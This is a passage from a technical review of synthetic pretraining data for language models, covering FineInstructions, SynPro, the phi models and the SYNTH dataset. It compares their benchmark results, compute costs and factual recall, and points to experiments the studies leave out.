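One source document was a post from a diabetes mailing list about how often to floss. The matching template asked about the effects of a medical condition, and was filled in to ask about diabetes. The answer, severe gum disease and dry mouth, came almost word for word from the post, including its misspellings. Copying limits how much the models can invent, but it also passes on the writer's mistakes.

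On average, about three pairs fitted into the length of the original document, so the researchers could compare the two forms of a corpus token for token. The table shows results for models with 1.8 billion parameters. In MixEval, the model writes out answers to questions from existing benchmarks, and another model marks them. MT-Bench-101 scores answers to realistic requests out of 10. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the FineInstructions model's answers to those of the model in that row.

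| Source corpus | Form of the training text | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens | Original documents | 17.8 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| 23 billion tokens | Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| 23 billion tokens | FineInstructions | 31.7 | 2.8 | – |
| 300 billion tokens | Original documents | 24.0 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| 300 billion tokens | Synthetic questions and answers from Nemotron-CC | 27.1 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
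| 300 billion tokens | FineInstructions | 33.0 | 3.9 | – |

These are large differences for the same number of tokens. With 7 billion parameters, FineInstructions still led 42.6 to 33.0 on MixEval. However, it was no better on MT-Bench-101, and the judge's preference for it fell to 59%.

### What the comparison leaves open

FineInstructions changes the form of a corpus but doesn't reduce the number of documents needed. The larger experiment still started from 300 billion tokens of web text, and most of the words in the answers came from it. SYNTH, by contrast, is a much smaller synthetic dataset intended to replace web text. FineInstructions also relies on models that other companies had already pretrained on web-scale text. Just running the 3-billion-parameter model once over the 300 billion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, more than half the compute used to pretrain the 1.8-billion-parameter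 model.

A more serious gap is that Patel and colleagues report no baseline with instruction tuning after pretraining. They compared a model trained only on questions and answers with a base model without SFT, on tests that require written answers. No developer would release that base model as an assistant. LIMA showed that a thousand demonstrations, which take almost no compute to train on, can teach a good base model how to respond. The experiment therefore can't show whether FineInstructions beats the usual sequence of pretraining and SFT or mostly makes a short SFT stage unnecessary.

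The scores on separate parts of MixEval suggest that both may be partly true. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the model trained on 300 billion tokens of original documents scored 20.4 and the FineInstructions model scored 20.9. Nearly two thirds of the overall lead came from DROP, which supplies a passage containing the information needed, and MMLU. On MMLU, the ordinary model scored 28.0, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the FineInstructions model scored 45.2. The ordinary model may have learned more of the MMLU answers than its score reflects. On the smaller corpus, however, FineInstructions also led on TriviaQA, by 13.2 to 3.2, so the question-and-answer form may help a model learn facts when there is less training text.

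Patel and colleagues anticipate the objection about format. They checked the responses by hand and found that all the models answered reasonably well, with few broken outputs. They also point out that the synthetic baselines turn documents into questions and answers too, so gains over those baselines must come from the variety of the templates, the copied answers and the filtering. This is a good reply for the synthetic baselines, and on the larger corpus their method leads the best of them by about 6 points. It doesn't answer the objection for the comparison with original documents, which is where the headline figures come from.

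The pipeline selects text as well as reshaping it. It skips menus, footers and passages that don't answer a question, while the ordinary model trains on all of them. Pretraining on the selected passages without the instructions would show how much of the gain comes from selection. This is worth trying because Hewitt and colleagues found that models could learn to follow instructions from training on responses alone.

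The researchers concede that ordinary pretraining would probably do better on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (e raised to the average loss per token). They didn't measure it, because they care about useful answers. But in Shen and colleagues' chess and mathematics experiments, a lower pretraining loss predicted better results after RL. A developer who plans a long RL stage should therefore test whether a model trained only on answers improves as much from RL as one pretrained the ordinary way. Only 0.58% of the generated instructions were mathematics and 0.25% were code, so the current dataset would be a poor start for RL on either subject.

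A fair test would give the FineInstructions model and the ordinary model the same SFT and then compare them again, which would be easy to do. Kodama and Oda did this with their mixtures, and Cheng and colleagues did it with one model. Early instruction data still helped in both cases. The gains were much smaller than the 14 points FineInstructions gained on the smaller corpus, though the methods and tests also differed.

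### Rewriting as a way to stretch scarce text

Rewriting has a clearer advantage when a developer has run out of text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave models only a tenth of the Chinchilla amount of text. The usual response is to train on the same text repeatedly, which eventually stops helping. Their method, SynPro, adds two kinds of rewriting, one that rephrases a document and one that turns it into another form, such as a question with an answer or a comparison.

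A 1-billion-parameter model does the rewriting, after RL with three rewards. The first is for clear writing and the second for staying faithful to the source. The third estimates how useful a rewritten text is to the model in pretraining:

usefulness = loss on the text now − loss on the text after training on a reference set

If training the model on the reference set makes a text easier for it to predict, the text probably teaches related skills that the model hasn't learned yet. Whenever pretraining stops improving, the researchers update the rewriting model and produce a new batch.

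The table gives average accuracy on nine tests of common sense, language and science. The last column is for a model trained on as many tokens as the SynPro model, all from different documents.

| Parameters | Text available | Repeating it | Adding rewritten versions | Unlimited new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion tokens | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
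| 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

Yu and Xiong measure the gain in effective tokens, the amount of new text that would give the same score in a single pass. Rewriting the text provided 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating it. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, 2.2 billion tokens of text provided 57 billion effective tokens when rewritten, compared with 15.5 billion when repeated.

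Part of this improvement could come from training on data that resembles the tests, since the reference set, FLAN, consists of academic tasks and the nine tests are academic too. But the 1.1-billion-parameter model also got better at predicting ordinary text, including text from corpora it hadn't trained on, which is harder to explain that way. Patel and colleagues expect their own method to do worse on this measure. SynPro may avoid that problem because it keeps the original documents in the training mix.

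Unlike the FineInstructions study, this one also finetuned the baseline. Before SFT, the 1.1-billion-parameter model pretrained on rewritten text scored 4.1 points higher than the one pretrained on repeated text. After the same SFT on FLAN, the gap was 3.7 points, so SFT hardly reduced the benefit of better pretraining data.

Faithfulness mattered a lot. Without training, the rewriting model gave wrong or unsupported answers to 57% of the questions it wrote. After RL with all three rewards, 96% of its output was faithful. When the researchers removed the faithfulness reward, the smallest model recovered 39% of the gap between repeated and new text, instead of 79%.

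The rewriting model required a moderate amount of extra compute. Training and running it took 118 of the 614 GPU-hours for the 1.1-billion-parameter model, or 19%. That share should fall for larger models if the rewriting model stays small. A developer with plenty of unused text has less reason to use a rewriting model, since new documents worked about as well.

The gain also didn't depend much on using a stronger outside model to do the rewriting. The researchers finetuned their own 400-million-parameter model on FLAN and then trained it to rewrite. Pretraining on its output recovered 68% of the gap, almost as much as with the outside model. Other companies' models still graded its writing during RL, but most of the benefit seems to have come from text the developer already had.

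## Can a small, rich supervised dataset replace a web-scale corpus?

Rewriting methods start from a large body of text that the developer already has. A developer can instead pretrain on a small, carefully designed set of explanations, questions and worked answers, with almost no web text. This has worked surprisingly well for models with about a billion parameters or fewer. But these datasets came from models that had learned from web-scale text, and the models trained on them contain little knowledge beyond what the datasets cover.

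### Textbooks written by GPT-3.5

The idea became prominent with phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python functions. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that most code on the web is poor training material because it depends on other files or only sets options. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 files for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to select about 6 billion tokens. They then used GPT-3.5 to generate just under a billion tokens of textbooks, plus 180 million tokens of exercises for finetuning.

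On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, phi-1 solved 50.6% in one attempt. StarCoder, which has 12 times as many parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%, and GPT-3.5 solved 47%. Before finetuning on the exercises, phi-1 scored 29%. Most of its pretraining text still came from the web, so its performance is partly due to filtering. In a smaller model, filtering raised the score from 12.2% to 17.7%, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%.

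Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, extended the approach to common sense and general knowledge. They picked 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like prose. Of the 30 billion tokens in phi-1.5's training data, only 6 billion came from real sources, and those were all code. They also trained two models of the same size with filtered web text.

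| Training data | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text and code | 60.4 | 47.8 | 30.9 | Below 3 |
| Almost entirely synthetic (phi-1.5) | 73.4 | 47.6 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Both | 74.0 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 44.6 |

Training on synthetic text greatly improved performance in grade-school mathematics but made no difference on HellaSwag. Adding web text to the synthetic text helped only a little. phi-1.5 could also follow simple instructions without SFT. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the exercises and answers in the textbooks it was trained on.

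### Why the phi models went back to the web

Cosmopedia, an open dataset from Hugging Face, followed the textbook recipe. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) later compared it with DCLM, a filtered web corpus. A model trained on Cosmopedia averaged 10.3 over 12 benchmarks, below the 13.8 of a model trained on DCLM.

While developing phi-4 at Microsoft, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic data, with more than 20 passes over each source (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). Compared with phi-3-medium, an earlier model trained on web and synthetic text, it scored 12.1 points higher on the HumanEval coding test and 4.9 points higher on competition mathematics, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA's factual questions. When direct rewrites of web pages made up half of the data, the TriviaQA gap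 narrowed to 7.7 points. Models trained only on synthetic data also hallucinated more.

Web text therefore returned to the training mix mainly as a source of facts. Abdin and colleagues had found that extra passes over the synthetic data improved reasoning scores more than fresh web pages did. The final phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, took 40% of its roughly 10 trillion training tokens from synthetic data, 15% from web pages and 15% from rewritten web pages. The rest was code, books and academic papers. The mix contained about 3.3 trillion tokens of distinct text, more than 100 times what phi-1.5 had used, so the phi series was no longer an example of a small dataset.

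### SYNTH: 80 billion tokens from 58,698 articles

In *It's All Training* (2026), the AI company Pleias and several European universities tried again without web text. Their dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers in eight languages. The source material, or "seeds", comes mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 of these are from a list of vital articles that Wikipedia's editors maintain, and the others cover law, medicine and chemistry. The researchers used only the introductions of the 40,000 lowest-ranked vital articles. The seeds total about 80 million tokens, so the dataset is roughly 1,000 times as large as its source text.

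Prompting one large model over and over gave repetitive questions, so the researchers trained smaller specialists:

- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote training examples for the specialists, in about 81,000 calls.
- A finetuned version of Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, wrote questions about each passage. A program randomly chose the type of question, its difficulty, the language and the kind of user asking.
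- Another specialist received the question, the passage and a related passage from elsewhere in the seeds. It wrote out reasoning and an answer as if it had to work the answer out.

A fifth of the questions were absurd, ambiguous or impossible to answer from the passage. Without them, a model would learn to answer every question confidently. SYNTH also includes editing, translation, creative writing, multiple-choice questions and answers based on supplied documents. For arithmetic, the researchers varied the numbers in about 3,000 problem templates. *SYNTH* (2025), the announcement of the first version, explains that they left out code because it would have delayed the release.

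The specialists had the facts in front of them when they wrote, which partly avoids the weakness Gudibande and colleagues found in models that imitated ChatGPT's style but lacked its knowledge.

The researchers trained models with 56 million to 600 million parameters, plus a mixture-of-experts model that has 13 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. None of them had a separate SFT or RLHF stage. This is partly a matter of naming. Nearly everything in SYNTH is a demonstration, so the training could equally be called SFT from random weights on about 78 million examples.

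### How good are the models?

The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 158 billion tokens, or about two passes over SYNTH. Qwen3-0.6B, an open model of the same size, was pretrained on about 36 trillion, nearly 230 times as many. The SYNTH model trailed it by an average of 4.7 points on 22 multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on eight open-ended ones. It fell well behind on tests that depend on broad web knowledge, such as ARC-Challenge (the harder half of the ARC science questions) and GeoBench. None of the tests involved writing code.

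Qwen3-0.6B differs from the SYNTH model in architecture and post-training as well as data. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained two copies of their own model on web text for the same number of steps. Neither copy could produce valid answers without finetuning, so they finetuned both on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions.

| Pretraining data | Later SFT | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
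|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, 9 billion tokens, 17 passes | Yes | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs from the web, 130 billion tokens, 1.2 passes | Yes | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | No | 42.2 | 24.3 |

The multiple-choice lead of 16 to 17 points is hard to interpret because the web models did no better than guessing. Like the ordinary model in the FineInstructions comparison, they may have learned more than their scores show. The lead of 11 to 14 points on open-ended questions is better evidence.

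Even there, the web models were trained on only about 100 million tokens of question-answering data, while the SYNTH model was trained on 158 billion. The missing experiment is to finetune a web-pretrained model on a few billion tokens of SYNTH. If that model matched the SYNTH model, SYNTH would look like a very good SFT dataset that works even better on top of ordinary pretraining. If it still did worse, the case for replacing the web corpus would be much stronger.

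Even so, the model in the Wikipedia row got less than half as many open-ended questions right as the model trained on SYNTH, despite training on all of English Wikipedia 17 times, including the articles behind SYNTH. Turning the articles into questions and answers, with help from models that could already reason, was far more useful than repeating them.

An outside test was much less favorable to SYNTH. Niklaus and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on various datasets for 21 billion tokens. SYNTH scored 10.0, slightly below Cosmopedia and well below DCLM's 13.8, though above the 8.8 for low-quality web text. Their benchmarks put three worked examples in the prompt and used a fill-in-the-blank format, while Pleias used a chat format and let its models reason before answering. Each group's test suits the kind of data that scored better on it. A chat format is closer to how people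 use an assistant, but the disagreement suggests that SYNTH's advantage depends heavily on the test format.

### What the reasoning adds

The researchers also retrained the 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH with the reasoning removed, keeping the number of training tokens the same.

| Test | With reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of 22 | 42.2 | 41.8 |
| Open-ended, average of 8 | 24.3 | 22.0 |
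| NuclearQA (nuclear engineering) | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.6 | 33.5 |
| TriviaQA | 24.0 | 25.3 |
| ConflictQA | 38.5 | 42.4 |

Reasoning helped most with specialist problems and avoiding common misconceptions, but barely helped with recall. These are single runs, so the smaller differences could be noise, but the version without reasoning still beat both web models easily. Most of SYNTH's lead must therefore come from something else, probably the question-and-answer format and the choice of subjects.

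### Facts that the seeds leave out

To measure factual knowledge, the researchers asked models about 500 subjects from the seed articles, then about 600 subjects with good Wikipedia articles that were not among the seeds. A stronger model split each answer into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The table compares their mixture-of-experts model with OLMoE, a web-trained model that also uses about a billion parameters per token. Accuracy is the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, excluding those it neither supported nor contradicted.

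| | Trained on SYNTH | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 50 billion | About 5.1 trillion |
| Declined to answer, seed subjects | 20% | 1% |
| Declined to answer, other subjects | 67% | 7% |
| Accuracy when it answered, seed subjects | 82% | 83% |
| Accuracy when it answered, other subjects | 62% | 81% |
| Supported claims when it answered, other subjects | 960 | 10,581 |

The SYNTH model matched OLMoE's accuracy on the chosen subjects with a hundredth of the training text, but OLMoE gave 11 times as many correct facts on other subjects. The unanswerable questions in the SYNTH model's training data were meant to teach it to decline questions it couldn't answer, and it declined most of them. However, a user who asks about a minor composer still doesn't get the information they wanted.

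*Rephrasing the Web* (2024) also concluded from an early rewriting experiment that synthetic data improved general understanding but could not impart new knowledge. The facts must come from the source text or the generator's memory, and SYNTH relies on the source text by design.

A developer can supply missing facts later by adding seed texts. The Pleias team did this for telecommunications, using about 93 million tokens of Wikipedia articles and technical standards to generate 460 million tokens of new training data. Finetuning the 600-million-parameter model on this data raised its score on a telecommunications test from 41.6% to 56.7%. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a company with good documents in a narrow field.

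### How many facts fit in a model?

A model's size also limits what it can store:

capacity in bits ≈ bits per parameter × number of parameters

*It's All Training* cites two estimates of how much information a model can store per parameter. Morris and colleagues got about 3.6 bits by training models on random strings, which a model can only memorize. Allen-Zhu and Li got about 2 bits for facts in invented biographies.

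At 2 bits per parameter, a 600-million-parameter model can hold 1.2 billion bits, or 15 bits for every token in SYNTH's seeds. Identifying one token from its vocabulary of about 65,500 takes at most 16 bits, and ordinary text needs far fewer because so much of it is predictable. The model therefore has room for essentially everything in the seeds, although training may not store all of it. The 56-million-parameter model has only 1.4 bits per seed token and probably has to leave out a lot.

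This helps to explain how SYNTH can compete with a corpus of 36 trillion tokens at this size. Qwen3-0.6B has the same capacity and can store only a tiny part of its training data, so small models gain a lot from careful selection of the facts they are trained on. Poor text may even crowd out good text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, mixing one part useful data with seven parts junk cut the capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20.

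The advantage should shrink as models grow. An 8-billion-parameter model has 200 bits of capacity for every seed token, so most of its capacity would go unused. Keeping SYNTH's proportions would take about a billion seed tokens, which are easy to find, since that is only an eighth of English Wikipedia. But at 1,000 generated tokens per seed token, the dataset would grow to about a trillion tokens and would no longer be small. Wikipedia also has few of the code repositories, forum arguments and repair manuals that larger models learn from.

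### Who paid for the teacher?

The models that wrote SYNTH acquired their language and reasoning skills from the kind of corpora SYNTH is meant to replace. Qwen3 8B, for example, generated the arithmetic. If it trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as the smaller Qwen3 model, its pretraining took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Training the 600-million-parameter student took about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly 1/3,000 as much.

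Whether that cost should count depends on who is asking. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out the cases for distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. At each position the student sees the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, which is more informative than seeing one chosen token. With the usual approximations, the total compute is

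6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens, and N_T and D_T are the teacher's. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second for running the teacher, and the third for training the teacher. Each of a and b is 1 if the developer has to spend the compute in the term it multiplies, and 0 otherwise.

| Situation | a: run the teacher | b: train the teacher |
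|---|---|---|
| Someone has already paid for the teacher and its predictions | 0 | 0 |
| The teacher exists, but the developer must run it | 1 | 0 |
| The developer trains a teacher and reuses its stored predictions for many students | 0 | 1 |
| The developer trains and runs a teacher for one student | 1 | 1 |

Busbridge and colleagues fitted their law to students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When the compute budget included training the teacher, training the student directly on text gave a lower loss than distillation. When the teacher already existed or its compute wasn't counted, distillation gave a lower loss up to a certain budget, which grew with the size of the student. With enough text and compute, direct training always matched distillation. Past some point, students of a given size learned less from stronger teachers.

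The exact law doesn't carry over to SYNTH, because SYNTH transfers text instead of probabilities and the text differs in content from the web. But the compute used to produce the data should still be counted. Pleias spent 6,145 GPU-hours producing the final corpus and 843 training the 600-million-parameter model. The two copies trained on web data took 945 and 1,019 GPU-hours, including finetuning.

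| Models sharing the corpus | GPU-hours per 600-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,988 |
| 4 (the number in the paper) | 2,379 |
| 40 | 997 |
| Someone else generated it | 843 |

The paper compares SYNTH with web text at equal training compute, which leaves out the compute used to generate SYNTH. A team that generated the corpus for a single model would use about seven times as much compute as it would with web text. The two approaches use the same total compute after about 40 models of this size, and anyone who downloads SYNTH avoids the generation compute entirely. None of these figures include the calls to Gemini or the development work, which brought the project to about 16,000 GPU-hours.

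Generating data can take even less compute when the source text supplies the facts. Niklaus and colleagues used Gemma 3 models of five sizes to turn web pages into mathematics problems, then trained student models on an equal mix of these problems and original web text. A student with 6.2 billion parameters scored 16.9 with data from a 1-billion-parameter generator and 16.7 with data from a 27-billion-parameter one. A 270-million-parameter generator was too weak, and the student trained on its data scored 14.4.

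A company building a small assistant today can reasonably ignore the teacher's pretraining, because open models already exist. A laboratory that wants to surpass every existing model is in a different position, because no better teacher is available. The teacher's pretraining must also be counted when we ask whether AI developers could have skipped web-scale pretraining altogether, and SYNTH is no evidence that they could.

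### A generator that learns from the corpus itself

A model can generate synthetic data without an outside teacher. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on a fixed set of web documents and found pairs of documents on related subjects. They trained the model to write the second document of each pair given the first, then had it write new documents based on the old ones. Finally, they trained a fresh model on the real and synthetic documents together. The only outside help was a small Qwen model, which they used to measure how similar two documents were.

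In their explanation, related documents express a shared idea c, so the probability of the second document d₂ given the first, d₁, is

P(d₂ | d₁) = sum over all ideas c of P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁)

To write a plausible second document, the generator has to infer what the first one was about. Ordinary pretraining handles one document at a time and doesn't teach this directly. In one example, the generator was given a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego and wrote an essay on espresso machines and a magazine-style piece comparing the city with New York.

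The table shows average accuracy on six question-answering tests. The comparison with more text used 200 billion unique tokens in the first row and 482 billion in the other rows.

| Model and available text | Repeating the text | Adding synthetic documents | Much more real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 47.7 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| 3 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.1 |
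| 6 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 58.3 | 59.6 | 60.6 |

The synthetic documents recovered between 42% and 58% of the gain from having much more real text. This shows that a corpus contains more information than a model learns by training on it repeatedly. Yu and Xiong reached a similar conclusion when they used their own small model to rewrite the text.

But the generator learns only from the corpus, and some of its documents contain fabricated claims. A fact-checking program found errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents from the smallest experiment and 6.5% from the largest, compared with 1.8% of real ones. Yang and colleagues also matched compute only for the final training runs, so the comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain the generator and produce the documents.

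The method needs no outside teacher, but it does need a large corpus. Even 10 billion tokens is about 125 times the text in SYNTH's seeds, and a generator trained only on those seeds would probably write very badly. Yang and colleagues note that their method can't be scaled down, because a model that is too small, or trained on too little data, may not write coherent text. So far, anyone starting from a few tens of millions of tokens needs a teacher trained on far more.

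### What if people wrote it?

People could in principle write SYNTH's 77,908,583 examples in place of the teacher model. This would cost $39 million to $78 million at the $0.50 to $1 per demonstration that Raghavendra and colleagues took from earlier work. At the $0.0023 they paid for each GPT-4o demonstration, the same number of examples would cost about $179,000.

The human figure is much too low. The average example in SYNTH has about 1,000 tokens, or 770 words, and a dollar would not pay for that much careful writing. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate the price of text deliberately low, assuming that people write 30 words a minute with no time to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. They also note that the 15th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, with about 40 million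 words, cost $32 million to produce before printing, or 80 cents a word.

| Price basis | SYNTH's seeds (60 million words) | All of SYNTH (60 billion words) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonstop typing at $3.85 an hour | $128,000 | $128 million |
| *Britannica*'s cost per word | $48 million | $48 billion |
| 6,145 GPU-hours at $2 | – | $12,300 |

The last row excludes the calls to Gemini, salaries and failed attempts, but even a tenfold error would leave a very large gap. The GPT-4o estimate is also high here, because Pleias ran small models on its own allocation of computing time.

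The first column suggests a more sensible use of human writers. If a field has no equivalent of Wikipedia, experts could write the source text and models could turn it into questions and answers. At *Britannica*'s rate, a million words would cost $800,000. That is expensive, but a hospital network or an engineering firm could afford it, and most would already have much of the text.

Web text is hard to replace because it is so cheap. At the typing rate, writing the 15 trillion tokens in the first section's example would cost about $24 billion. Developers usually get text like that for almost nothing, because its writers aren't paid for its use in training. Kandpal and Raffel think they should be. If courts or legislators agreed, a small corpus of licensed or purpose-written text would become far more attractive.

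### Larger models

Nobody has published a test of the full SYNTH recipe on a dense model with more than 600 million parameters. The mixture-of-experts model has more parameters in total, but it uses only a billion per token and trained on less than one pass of the data. The nearest evidence at a larger size is Microsoft's 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on different synthetic data and lost a lot of factual recall. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with up to 6.2 billion parameters, but half of their training text was ordinary web pages.

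The 2025 announcement of SYNTH expresses doubt that fully synthetic training can yet build a "gpt-5 at home". According to the 2026 paper, the difficulty of the exercises was set for small models, and larger ones would need code, tool use and much longer tasks. As a start on tool use, the 600-million-parameter model was trained on another 1.5 billion tokens, about 70% of them from tool-use examples. It then scored 53.1% on a standard test of calling functions correctly, compared with 49.2% for Google's specialized FunctionGemma, which has 270 million parameters.

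It is also unclear how much people would like these models as assistants. The main tests have short answers that a program or a judge model can mark, and the paper reports no human comparisons of ordinary replies. The researchers also didn't try RLHF or RL with verifiable rewards afterwards, so nobody knows whether 158 billion tokens of SYNTH prepare a model for RL as well as several trillion tokens of web text do. A useful next experiment would train an 8-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens made from a much larger set of seeds, then compare it with a web-pretrained model of the same size after giving both the same SFT and RL.
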